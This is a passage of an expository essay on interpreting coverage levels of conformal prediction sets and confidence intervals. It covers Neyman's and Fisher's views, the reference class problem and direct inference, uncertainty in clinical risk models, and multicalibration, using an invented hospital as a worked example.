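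The statistician R. A. Fisher, Neyman's rival, worried about cases like these, and Robert Buehler later defined them precisely. A relevant subset is a class of cases, recognisable from the data, in which the method's success rate stays above the stated level, or stays below it, by some fixed margin whatever the unknown truth is. An opponent who finds one can bet against the stated odds and expect to profit. Fisher seems to have believed that his prediction ranges for normally distributed data were safe from such an opponent. Shafer and Vovk report that they were not, and that this helped persuade most scientists to adopt Neyman's interpretation.

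Lee analyses an example from a 2016 paper by Morey and colleagues. A rescue ship is looking for the hatch of a sunken submarine. The submarine is 10 metres long and the hatch is exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. The hatch lies between them if one came from the front half and the other from the back half, which happens half the time. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a 50 percent confidence interval for the hatch's position.

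But the distance between the bubbles gives a great deal away. If they are more than 5 metres apart, they can't have come from the same half, and the hatch is certain to be between them. If they are closer together than that, at a distance of d metres, the point midway between them can be anywhere along 10 − d metres of hull, and the hatch is between the bubbles for d of those metres. The chance is therefore

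d / (10 − d).

This is one in three for bubbles 2.5 metres apart, matching the 33 percent Lee found by simulation, and one in nine for bubbles 1 metre apart. A captain who knew only that the method works half the time would trust a 1-metre interval as much as a 6-metre one.

Lee used the Brier score to measure how much knowing the interval's width improves a forecast. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the hatch and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always declaring that the interval contains the hatch, as Neyman advised, scores 0.5. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, and a forecast based on the width scores about 0.12.

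Singleton sets can be a class of this kind for a hospital, as they were for the invented hospital in the previous section, where they were right 85 percent of the time. They aren't a relevant subset in Buehler's strict sense, because the 85 percent doesn't come from a theorem. But a hospital can count how many of its singletons were right, because true diagnoses often become known. Neyman's statistician usually can't make such a count, because nobody ever learns a drug's exact average effect.

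In her reply to a reader who raised the problem of singletons, Hullman suggests that a system could withhold some sets, such as singletons or very small sets. In the invented hospital, that would leave 400 patients with sets that are right 97.5 percent of the time and 600 patients with no set.

### The hospital's own rate

Someone who holds this view can dismiss most of these examples, because the claim is only about the procedure. But the theorem's 90 percent is an average over calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues object that a hospital using a single calibration set follows a different procedure, with its own coverage rate.

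Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2026), in *Extreme conformal prediction*, give a formula for how much the coverage rate varies from one calibration set to another. For n independent calibration cases with no tied scores, the rate follows the distribution

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between zero and one. With ten cases and α = 0.1, l is 1 and the distribution is Beta(10, 1). The chance of a rate below r is then r to the tenth power, which gives the 20 percent chance of falling below 85 percent calculated earlier. By the same formula, half of all hospitals that calibrate on ten cases would have a rate above 93 percent, and one in 20 would have a rate below 74 percent. Every one of them could correctly cite the same theorem.

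Here are the formula's results for the three sizes of calibration set that Kladny and colleagues tried on their tissue images:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of the coverage rate | Average rate | Chance of a rate below 85 percent | Kladny and colleagues' finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent of sets |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2 percent | 11 percent | shortfall remains |
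| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0 percent | 1.5 percent | shortfall gone |

The average barely changes from row to row. A hospital that judged its method by the average alone would see no reason to collect more than ten cases.

A hospital that calibrates more strictly, as suggested earlier, can guarantee, for example, that coverage will be at least 90 percent for at least 95 percent of calibration sets. With 200 calibration cases, it would use the 188th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 181st. The chance of coverage below 90 percent is then about 3 percent, but the prediction sets are larger, with average coverage of 93.5 percent. With fewer than 29 calibration cases, even the largest score is too low a threshold, so the prediction sets would have to contain every possible answer.

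Kladny and colleagues say that such guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic given what 200 calibration cases can achieve. Duchi (2025) is more optimistic, showing in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* that split conformal methods come close to their target with high probability once the calibration data are fixed.

The two-part guarantee raises Neyman's problem again one level up. Its 95 percent is a success rate for drawing calibration sets, and the hospital has drawn only one. By Neyman's reasoning, that set either gives 90 percent coverage or it doesn't. In 2025, Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths proposed a Bayesian reading that drops this restriction and treats the calibration scores as evidence about how the threshold now in use will perform. The result for coverage is the same Beta distribution, but it now describes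 how unsure the hospital should be about its own coverage rate. A hospital with ten calibration cases could say there is a 20 percent chance that its rate is below 85 percent. That is a probability about a single hospital, which Neyman would not have allowed, but it still concerns all the hospital's patients together.

Shafer and Vovk avoid the problem by having the hospital learn the true diagnosis after each prediction, add the case to its data and recalibrate before the next patient. They prove that the misses in such a sequence are independent of one another, even though each prediction reuses nearly all the data behind the previous one. The share of correct sets in the hospital's own records will therefore settle at the promised level, which a fixed threshold does not guarantee.

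This is the best case for the view, because it makes the level a fact about one hospital's actual patients, with no need to imagine other calibration sets. But the hospital has to find out every patient's true diagnosis soon. A patient whom it wrongly sends home with "migraine" may go to a different hospital when he gets worse, and then his case will never enter the data.

### Whether a doctor can act on it

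If the level is not a probability for the particular set a patient receives, it is unclear how a doctor should use it. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, presses this objection with the example of a woman who has a cough and a mild fever and tests positive on a rapid flu test. The test detects 75 percent of flu cases and gives a negative result for 98 percent of people without flu, and 10 percent of the patients have flu. Of 1,000 patients, 75 of the 100 with flu will test positive, along with 18 of the 900 without it. So 75 of the 93 positive results, or 81 percent, are correct, and her doctor uses that figure to decide whether to prescribe an antiviral.

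Yet this woman already has flu or doesn't, just as a finished interval contains its constant or doesn't. Anyone who refuses to give the interval a probability for that reason would have to refuse the 81 percent as well. Few doctors would accept that, and Lee is right that frequentist statisticians routinely calculate such figures.

*Confidence as Forecast* makes a similar argument with a shell game. Three cups hide three ranges of dollar amounts, one of which contains a secret sum. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing cup from the other two, and the player may switch. As in the Monty Hall problem, switching wins two times in three. Lee argues that a player who refuses to assign a probability to her first cup has no reason to switch, and that a player who declares that it holds the right range has a reason to keep it. By keeping their first cup, both win only a third of the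 time and, at Lee's stakes, lose an average of $5 a game.

The argument works against the slogan that an interval "either covers or it doesn't", which Lee says he deliberately reads strictly. It is less damaging to Neyman, who had his own account of how rates guide action. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) calls it "inductive behavior". The statistician finds out how often things happen, guesses at the mechanism behind those frequencies, and works out rules for acting on observations so that the actions succeed as often as possible. The user decides what counts as success. Neyman's examples include a crook who loads a die and an insurance company with a table of death rates. The crook can profit without a probability for the next throw, and the company can set its premiums without one for any named customer.

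In the shell game, Neyman's player would compare the rule "always stay" with the rule "always switch" and choose the one that wins twice as often. The doctor would prescribe the antiviral after a positive test because that rule treats the right illness 81 percent of the time. Neither has to make any claim about the particular cup or patient.

So the view can guide action, but the printed coverage level is often the wrong rate to use. Suppose a doctor skips further tests whenever the set contains a single diagnosis. In the invented hospital, that rule is right 85 percent of the time, and on Neyman's account she needs this figure. The 90 percent is the success rate of announcing for every patient that the set contains the true diagnosis, and no doctor does only that.

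The doctor could also ask how often her rule is right for men over 60, or for men over 60 with diabetes. Each answer is also a success rate for a procedure, and a doctor who follows Neyman can use any of these rates without assigning a probability to the man in front of her. But different rates may lead her to choose different treatments for him, and Neyman's theory does not determine which rate she should use.

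## The view that the group rate is the right degree of belief until more is known

Neyman's doctor chooses a rule for treating patients and never states how likely it is that the list in front of her is right. Most doctors would want to state it, and an old and natural way to do so is to use the group's rate. If 90 percent of the hospital's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis, and this patient's list is one of the hospital's sets, she can be 90 percent confident that it contains his. Philosophers call this step from a group's rate to one of its members direct inference.

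Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, and that is all anyone knows, the probability that Flint has fleas is 5 percent. Insurers and weather forecasters routinely reason this way. So did the doctor in Lee's flu example, who knew that 81 percent of positive tests were correct and took that as the chance that her patient had flu.

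On this view, 90 percent is the degree of belief that the doctor's information justifies, not a fact about the patient's body, and it can change when the doctor learns more. Shafer and Vovk warned that someone who offers odds on a prediction set may want to withdraw them after seeing the case. Defenders of direct inference can accept this warning, because they ask the doctor to keep the odds only until she has a reason to change them.

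### When one case can stand for the others

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) explains what counts as a reason for people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, expressed as betting odds. The condition is exchangeability. Earlier this was an assumption about calibration data, but here it describes the doctor's own beliefs and requires that the order in which right and wrong sets turn up make no difference to her. She can still be sure that some cases are much harder than others, provided that she can't tell which.

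A theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 implies that someone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of cases must be certain that the share of right sets will settle at some value p. If she then learned p and nothing else, she would have to give each set probability p of being right. Two doctors who started with different opinions would then have to agree on this probability, as long as both regarded the cases as exchangeable.

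People can easily forget that the group rate is the right degree of belief only until more is known about the individual. Dawid imagines a large number of students about to take an exam, one of whom is called Karl. An examiner who knows that 20 percent will fail, but knows nothing about any individual, should give Karl a 20 percent probability of failing. If she then hears that Karl is particularly bright, she still believes that 20 percent of the students will fail, but she no longer has grounds for applying that figure to him.

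The 90 percent also stops being the right degree of belief for the doctor when she learns the patient's age or sees a single diagnosis on his list, if she thinks such facts affect how often the sets are right. Learning that he was born on a Tuesday would presumably make no difference. The 90 percent is still right for a hospital administrator who picks a case number at random without opening the file.

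Dawid's example gets harder when there are many exams. Suppose Karl fails 10 percent of his exams, and 40 percent of students fail Statistics. Someone who knows only Karl's record should give him a 10 percent chance of failing Statistics, and someone who knows only the Statistics results should give him 40 percent. Anyone who knows both has to weigh Karl's ability against the difficulty of the exam, and Dawid notes that the mathematics is far from simple.

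Even unlimited resits wouldn't necessarily reveal Karl's true risk, because each failure might damage his confidence and each pass might improve it. Dawid compares this to an urn with one red ball and one green ball, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The share of red draws eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between zero and one, depending on luck in the early draws. Before the first draw, the sensible probability of red is one half.

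### The narrowest class with reliable figures

Karl's two failure rates are an instance of the reference class problem, which John Venn wrote about in 1866 and Hans Reichenbach put in its standard form in 1949. A single case belongs to many classes with different rates, so direct inference gives a different probability for each class. Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If Flint is a dachshund and there are reliable figures for dachshunds, those replace the figures for dogs.

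A good argument for using narrower groups is that, when the rates are accurate, their forecasts have a Brier score at least as good as forecasts for the whole, and usually better. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, in the case where the sets are right for only 64 percent of men over 60, a doctor who always says 90 percent scores 0.090, where lower is better. A doctor who quotes the rate for each patient's combination of sex and age scores 0.077. By Reichenbach's rule, she should tell a man over 60 that his set has a 64 percent chance of being right, if she considers a count of 150 men reliable.

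The best-known difficulty arises when classes overlap. Thorn supposes that 60 percent of small-breed dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live for at least twelve years. A dachshund belongs to both classes, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Neither class is narrower than the other, so the rule does not determine which rate to use. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases until someone collects data on the overlap.

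Thorn thinks that a probability between 40 and 60 percent is reasonable if nothing else is known. An in-between value seems fair for Flint, but it would mislead the doctor as long as the hospital publishes coverage only by sex and by age. The sets are right for 86 percent of men and 82 percent of patients over 60, both below the overall 90 percent. If being male and being older each make the sets less reliable, the sets will probably be right less often for men over 60 than for either group. The published totals show that the rate for men over 60 can't exceed 84 percent.

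Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* describes a more extreme conflict. A hundred prisoners are in a yard when 95 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows the other five standing against the wall but is too grainy to identify them. Alex was in the yard, so it seems we can be 95 percent confident that he took part. Then we learn that Alex is a pacifist and that only 5 percent of pacifists ever take part in assaults. The two classes overlap, and there are no figures for pacifists in that yard. Giving the probability that Alex took part as a range from 5 to 95 percent would be almost no help.

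Narrowing the group can also reverse a comparison. Bolinger cites the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants in 1973. Within departments, the trend favored women. Their overall rate was lower because they applied in larger numbers to the departments that rejected most applicants. A woman estimating her chances from the university-wide figures would have concluded that her sex counted against her, and she might well have been wrong about her department.

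Reichenbach's rule also needs some limit on what counts as a class. The class made up of this patient and every past patient whose set was wrong is smaller than the class of men over 60, and its coverage rate is close to zero, but no sensible doctor would use it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed this problem in 1961, and later theories have mostly dealt with it by admitting only classes from which people can properly generalise to new cases. Thorn reasonably objects that these theories don't specify which classes those are.

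The narrowest class, the patient alone, is no use either. To deal with this, Kyburg proposed stating what is known about each class as a range. A narrower class overrides a broader one only if the broader class's range doesn't fit inside the narrower one's. The range for the patient alone is zero to 100 percent, which contains every other range, so it overrides none of them. Men over 60 with diabetes have the same range if the hospital hasn't counted them, so the doctor can stay with 64 percent.

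However, Kyburg's rule gives an odd result before the hospital has counted the men over 60. The published totals put their rate between 64 and 84 percent. She drops the 86 percent figure for men because it falls outside that range, but keeps the 82 percent figure for patients over 60 because it falls inside, even though it is near the top and she has no reason to favour the top. Thorn argues from a different example that Kyburg's rule allows some inferences that it should block, and prefers to start from the expected rate in the narrower class. If every count compatible with the totals were equally likely, that expected rate would be 74 percent.

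In 1971, Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class instead, meaning the broadest one that no relevant fact divides into parts with different rates. His rule is often close to Reichenbach's, because both require the doctor to narrow the class when she knows that a subgroup has a different rate. Salmon's rule has the advantage that it also specifies when to stop narrowing. If eye colour makes no difference to coverage, restricting the count to patients with brown eyes would only throw away data.

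However, a hospital can rarely show that a class is homogeneous. Among the 150 men over 60 in the invented hospital, 30 have diabetes. The difference between their coverage rate and that of the other 120 has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so coverage could be 15 points lower for the diabetics without anyone noticing.

### Why no theory of probability avoids the choice

Philosophers used to regard the reference class problem as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every useful interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem. The classical interpretation counts equally likely possibilities, but the answer depends on how one lists them. For two coin tosses, the chance of two heads comes out as one in three if the possibilities are zero, one and two heads, but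 one in four if they are the four ordered outcomes. The propensity interpretation treats probability as a physical tendency to produce an outcome, and that tendency depends on which features of the situation count as part of the set-up.

A person can have a degree of belief without choosing a group whose rate it should match. But a theory that requires only that her beliefs be consistent with each other gives her no guidance, since it allows her to be 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. Once the theory also requires her to respect known rates, it has to specify which ones.

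Hájek's solution begins by separating two questions. The first is whether there is a single correct probability that this patient's set is right. Hájek thinks there isn't, because probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually start with the plain probabilities of events and define conditional probability as a ratio of two of them:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

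Hájek takes conditional probability as basic. The hospital's figures then don't contradict each other. The set is right with probability 90 percent given that he is a patient there, 82 percent given that he is over 60, and 64 percent given that he is a man over 60.

That answers the first question convincingly. Hájek concedes that the second question, which of these probabilities the doctor should act on, remains open.

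She might hope that the choice will stop mattering once the description is detailed enough. As she adds facts about the patient, the rate for people like him might change at first and then settle. Dawid calls such a limit "deep" risk and doubts that it generally exists. There is no obvious reason why the rate should settle, and evidence that it does would be hard to collect because she would soon run out of matching patients.

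Even if the rate did settle, it might settle at a useless value. With enough detail about the thumb, the coin, the air and the table, a physicist could perhaps predict a toss perfectly, and the probability of heads would be zero or one. Dawid suspects that nobody who talks about the probability of heads means to include that much detail. The rate may be stable under some less detailed description, but we can only hope so even for coins, and that hope doesn't justify assuming that a patient has a deep risk of dying within a year. The problem is worse for a prediction set, because a complete enough description of a sick man would include the disease the set is meant to predict.

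Dawid shows that if forecasts based on limited information are valid, then valid forecasts based on more information must average out to them over the same cases. So if the hospital's 64 percent is accurate for older men, more detailed rates would be higher for some of these men and lower for others, but would still average 64 percent. A doctor who has the details needed for a more specific rate should use that rate instead.

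Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting from individual forecasts and testing them against group rates. The forecasts must match the observed rate in every group that the forecaster's information can pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who use the same information and pass all these tests must agree more and more closely as the series goes on. Multicalibration, the subject of the next section, imposes a similar requirement on a chosen collection of groups. Dawid's result gives limited help with one patient, because no method is certain to pass every test and a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite set of people without failing in the long run.

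### A dispute about patients' risks

Two philosophers of medicine have argued over whether it helps to call a patient's risk a degree of belief. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, starts from a Mayo Clinic leaflet for people considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In a low-risk population, 3 percent have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2 percent with it. Doctors usually talk as if each patient had a 3 percent tendency towards a heart attack, which the drug reduces to 2 percent.

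Fuller points out that nobody has shown that heart attacks are a matter of chance in this way. If they aren't, each patient's tendency is either zero or 100 percent, and the average matches no patient's tendency. Even if heart attacks are a matter of chance, tendencies probably vary widely, since the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1 percent to over 50 percent across common patient groups.

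Fuller's best argument compares a die with an urn. A die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3 percent tendency to land on grey, which anyone can discover by examining it. If someone draws a ball without looking from an urn of 100 balls, three of them grey, the probability that it is grey is also 3 percent, but this comes from the number of grey balls in the urn and not from any property of the ball drawn. Medical studies count outcomes in populations, so their patients are like the balls. Fuller concludes that 3 percent is the degree of belief a doctor ought to have, given the study and no other evidence about the patient.

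This fits prediction sets, because a coverage rate is also a count over many cases. It also keeps the doctor from reading too much into the figures. A fall from 3 to 2 percent might mean that the statin prevented one heart attack per 100 people, or that it prevented three and caused two. She can compare the two percentages and decide on treatment without knowing which happened.

In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) replies that Fuller has solved the wrong problem. If the doctor knows only the 3 percent rate in one population, that should be her degree of belief. But the patient may also be diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and then the doctor has several rates to choose from. Calling each rate a degree of belief doesn't settle which one she should adopt.

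Devanesan's example is a patient who takes two drugs. Studies have measured the effect of each drug on its own, but nobody knows how they interact. The benefits might add up or cancel out, or the combination might do harm. Devanesan writes that no degree of belief would be rational for the doctor to adopt. She needs a causal model of how the drugs work together.

Devanesan is right about the gap in Fuller's account, and Fuller partly admits it, writing that part of the problem remains unresolved because the figure is still a fact about the population. But it seems too strong to say that no degree of belief is rational. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe both drugs, and Devanesan also writes that anyone who needs to act must have a degree of belief to act on. Fuller allows the doctor to start from the population rate and revise it as independent evidence comes in. The doctor can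 do that even with poor evidence, though two reasonable doctors may then reach different numbers.

The advice to look for causes also applies to prediction sets. Suppose the hospital finds that its sets miss heart attacks in older men because these often cause no chest pain. Diabetes can also mask chest pain, so the doctor has reason to expect even worse coverage for older men with diabetes, although there are too few of them to measure it.

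### The price of a narrower class

All the rules for choosing a class run into the same statistical limit. If a coverage rate p comes from counting n independent cases, its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

At a rate of 90 percent the formula gives:

| Patients in the class | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 900 | 1.0 percentage point |
| 225 | 2.0 points |
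| 100 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points |

A doctor needs four times as many patients to halve the error in her estimate of the group rate, but each yes-or-no fact she adds to the description may halve the number of patients who match it.

A narrow class gives a better estimate only if its true rate differs enough from that of the broad class. Suppose the doctor can use a rate from 900 patients or a rate from the 20 who most resemble her own patient. The small group's rate has the lower average squared error only if its true rate is more than about six and a half points away from the large group's. For the men over 60 in the invented hospital, the narrow class is clearly better, because their 64 percent has a standard error of about four points and is 18 points below the rate for everyone over 60.

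She doesn't have to pick one class and ignore the rest. Suppose the sets were right for 15 of the 30 older men with diabetes, or 50 percent, compared with 64 percent for all older men. If she expects subgroups of this kind to vary by about seven points around the 64 percent, a standard Bayesian calculation treats that expectation as equivalent to 50 further patients. Her estimate for a diabetic is then

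(0.64 × 50 + 15) / (50 + 30) = 0.59.

The data determine most of this answer, but the seven points are her own judgment.

*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on legal evidence, recommends choosing the class with statistical methods for model selection. These methods favour classifications that fit the data and penalise those with more categories than the data can support. This advice is sensible and removes much of the freedom to pick a convenient class. But the classification that should predict best over many cases may still ignore the one fact that matters for this patient.

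Dawid accepts a similar compromise. Forecasts from very detailed information could in principle be sharper, but they are harder to check and more likely to be wrong. A forecaster might therefore choose to use only a few simple characteristics, and Dawid suggests that for courts a statute could list them. The forecaster may then have to ignore something relevant about the person.

### How sure the doctor can be of the rate

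The prediction sets might be right for 18 of 20 similar patients or for 810 of 900. A doctor who simply adopts the observed rate would be 90 percent confident in both cases. But if the sets were then wrong for the next ten patients, the first rate would drop to 60 percent and the second only to 89. Bolinger calls a degree of belief resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much, and argues that a person should treat a question as closed only if their degree of belief is resilient and the remaining doubt is too small to affect what they should do. By that standard, 18 out of 20 might be enough to choose the next test, but not to stop looking for other diagnoses.

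In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that medical prediction models should show this difference. Their example is CRASH, an online tool for patients with serious head injuries. For an imaginary 54-year-old, the tool gives a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95 percent uncertainty interval from 47.7 to 69.3 percent. The whole interval indicates a high risk. If it had run from 8 to 89 percent, the doctor might have decided not to use the model for this patient.

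Intervals that wide occur. In a simulation by members of the group, models built from small samples could give the same person a risk almost anywhere between zero and 100 percent, depending on which patients were in the sample. The estimates are least certain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the data contain few others like them.

The uncertainty can also change the estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5 percent. The fitted model puts his risk at 5.1 percent. But the model's coefficients are uncertain, and averaging his risk over their plausible values gives 4.7 percent, so he shouldn't have the biopsy. A difference this small matters only to people close to their threshold, but it shows that the fitted model's estimate isn't always the best one to act on.

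Most people find an interval around a probability hard to interpret, so some statisticians suggest reporting how many similar patients the data effectively contained. For the patient with the head injury, the interval is about as wide as one from a simple count of outcomes among 80 people. That number can exceed the number of patients who match him, because a model also uses data from patients who are only partly similar.

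Riley and colleagues don't recommend showing the uncertainty to every patient by default, since many struggle with even a single percentage. The patients and relatives they consulted mostly wanted it to be available. One remembered a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and now wondered how reliable that figure was.

These intervals show how much an estimate might change with a different sample of patients. They don't account for uncertainty about which characteristics the model should use, and so about which reference class to choose. An earlier study of heart disease in England, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, varied that choice and others, such as how to handle missing data and whether to allow for changes in heart disease rates over time. Patients' predicted risks changed considerably, but the usual measures of accuracy across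 the population did not reflect this. Depending on the model, up to 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing a statin.

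## The view that consistency across many overlapping groups is enough

The English heart disease models performed about equally well across the population but gave many patients different risks. Machine learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It looks like the reference class problem repeated for millions of people, because each model groups patients differently and the data don't seem to favour one grouping over another. A hospital that picks one of these models would then be making arbitrary decisions about many patients.

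Aaron Roth, a computer scientist, and Alexander Tolbert, a philosopher, think a hospital can avoid this. Their 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, separates forecasting for one person from choosing a model that forecasts for many. They accept that the first problem has no general solution. For example, the chance that one rodeo spectator got in without paying might be 99, 33 or 10 percent, depending on how one classifies him. But they argue that two models can't both pass testing if their forecasts differ substantially for many people, because those people are themselves a reference class, and the hospital can count their outcomes.

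A doctor who relies on this argument wants a model whose forecasts match the observed rates in every class that anyone can name and measure. She then uses that model's forecast for her patient instead of looking for the one right class to put him in.

### Matching the rate in every listed group

Suppose a model gives each person e a probability f(e) of some event, and F(e) is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Roth and Tolbert call the model ε-consistent with a reference class S if its average forecast in S is within ε of the observed rate:

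| E[ f(e) | e ∈ S ] − E[ F(e) | e ∈ S ] | ≤ ε

Here E means the average. If a model gives men over 60 an average probability of 70 percent and their true rate is 64 percent, it is consistent with that class for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.05. A model is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is consistent with all of them. The classes can overlap, and they can be defined by the model's own predictions, as in "everyone to whom the model gives 20 percent".

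Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. It resembles Salmon's demand for homogeneous classes, but Salmon's condition covers every possible subdivision, which no finite set of data can check. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated model always exists for a listed collection of groups, and that the data needed to find one grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Twenty yes-or-no features define about 3.5 billion groups if a group may leave some features open, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. The size of the rarest group is the harder limit, because the data needed also grow as that group gets smaller.

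However, multicalibration doesn't settle what to say about each person. The invented hospital's published totals were consistent with a coverage rate for men over 60 anywhere from 64 to 84 percent. The two ends of that range can be treated as two models that forecast whether the set contains the true answer. Both models match the observed rate exactly for all patients, women, men, people under 60 and people over 60. Yet their forecasts differ by 20 percentage points for everyone over 60 and by nearly 9 points for everyone younger. Roth and Tolbert call a pair like this a statistical evidence paradox.

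### Making two models agree

Their solution is a procedure called Reconcile, from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. It needs two models and a set of cases that neither model was trained on:

1. Find everyone for whom the two forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of the population.
2. Split these people into two parts, according to which model gives the higher forecast.
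3. In each part, compare both models' average forecasts with the observed rate.
4. Choose the model and the part where a correction would reduce the squared error most. Shift all of that model's forecasts in that part by the same amount, so that their average matches the observed rate. Then go back to step 1.

Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of the population. These people fall into two groups, according to which model predicts the higher value. The larger group contains at least ε/2 of the population, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε. The observed rate in that group can't be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is wrong by more than ε/2 on average there.

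The correction always makes the model more accurate. A model's average squared error within a group has two components: the spread of its errors around their average, and the square of that average. Shifting every forecast by the same amount leaves the spread alone and removes the other component. Across the whole population, the Brier score therefore falls by exactly

(the group's share of the population) × (the size of the shift)².

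Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least ε/2 × (ε/2)², or ε³/8. The score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they end only when the models agree about almost everyone.

For the hospital's two models, set ε at 5 percentage points. The models then disagree about all 1,000 patients. Model A gives the higher forecast for women over 60 and men under 60, who number 500 together. Its average forecast for them is 96.8 percent, and Model B's is 84.8 percent. Suppose the hospital checks its records and finds that the sets were right for 484 of the 500, or 96.8 percent. Model B is wrong, so its forecasts for these patients go up by 12 points. Assuming that Model A is also right everywhere else, Model B changes as follows:

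| | Model A | Model B at the start | After two corrections | After four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 91 percent | 100 percent | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| Women over 60 | 100 percent | 80 percent | 92 percent | 100 percent |
| Men under 60 | 95 percent | 87 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| Men over 60 | 64 percent | 84 percent | 72 percent | 64 percent |

After four corrections the models differ by less than 5 points for every patient, and the procedure stops. The error showed up in the group "older women and younger men", for which nobody would have thought to publish a coverage rate. With only four combinations of sex and age, the hospital could have counted each one. The procedure is more useful when there are a million combinations and nobody knows which to count.

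Roth and colleagues have a good explanation for why predictive multiplicity still occurs in practice. Developers usually search for the most accurate model of a fixed type, such as decision trees of limited depth, and several models of that type can be equally accurate. A corrected model need not be of the same type, so it can be more accurate than all of them.

### How many cases it takes

Roth and Tolbert estimate how many rounds and cases it would take for two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 to produce forecasts that agree within 5 percentage points for 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence. They calculate 0.1/0.05³ = 800 rounds and about 34,000 cases, which they consider reasonable for any large prediction problem.

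These figures come from formulas that leave out constant factors, as Roth and Tolbert indicate by writing that the numbers "scale" in this way. The 2023 paper includes the constants. For models with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, and a target of disagreement on less than a share α of the population, the number of rounds is at most

(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²).

In the same example, that is 25,600 rounds, which is still easy for a computer. The amount of data needed is a bigger problem. With α, ε and the error probability all set to 0.05, the paper's explicit bound requires about a billion cases, and even then it guarantees only that the models disagree about no more than 10 percent of people. The bound allows for the worst possible starting models, and real ones should need far fewer cases. But a hospital shouldn't treat the 34,000 as an estimate of how many patients it needs.

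Roth and Tolbert put more weight on the fact that the bound doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much the hospital records about each patient. This is an advantage over narrowing a reference class one feature at a time, which soon leaves the doctor with no matching patients. The procedure only measures rates in large groups.

Roth and colleagues also propose that outsiders should be able to challenge a model. A challenger names a group, and the model's owner tests the model for that group on a reserved set of cases. If the group is large enough and its average forecast is far enough from its observed rate, the owner must correct the model. One reserved set can be used for an enormous number of challenges. An association of older men with diabetes could bring a challenge, but a single patient couldn't, because a group of one is too small to test.

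### Prediction sets with the same coverage in every listed group

So far the prediction sets have stayed the same, and only the forecast of how often they are right has changed. A hospital could instead change the sets so that they are right 90 percent of the time in every listed group. Calibrating each group separately achieves this if the groups don't overlap. But a man over 60 belongs to both the men and the over-60s, and the two groups may have different thresholds. Barber and colleagues give him the larger of the two sets, which is safe but often much too large.

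Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, build his threshold by adding up an adjustment for each group he belongs to. They choose all the adjustments together by quantile regression, which here fits thresholds that about 90 percent of scores fall below. The fit includes the new patient's own score, recalculated for each possible answer, so that he is treated in the same way as the calibration patients. For n calibration cases and a list of k groups, the coverage for every listed group G is between

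1 − α and 1 − α + k / ((n + 1) × P(G)),

where α is again the allowed miss rate and P(G) is the group's share of the population. A version that adds some randomness achieves exactly 1 − α in every group.

With 999 calibration patients and four groups (women, men, under 60 and over 60), coverage for people over 60, who are 30 percent of patients, would be between 90 and 91.3 percent. If the hospital adds a fifth group, older men with diabetes, who are 3 percent of patients, the upper limit on their coverage is above 100 percent. The guarantee then allows prediction sets so large that they always contain the true answer.

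This solves part of the doctor's problem, because the coverage rate is 90 percent both for men and for people over 60, so she no longer has to choose between conflicting rates. That is a good reason to prefer group coverage to marginal coverage, even for someone who cares only about one patient.

It still doesn't guarantee the same coverage for people who belong to both groups. In the invented hospital, coverage for men over 60 could be as low as 80 percent. The hospital can add men over 60 to the list, but then the same problem arises for men over 60 with diabetes. Zhang and Candès warn that a long list can lead to wide prediction ranges, because each group has few calibration cases.

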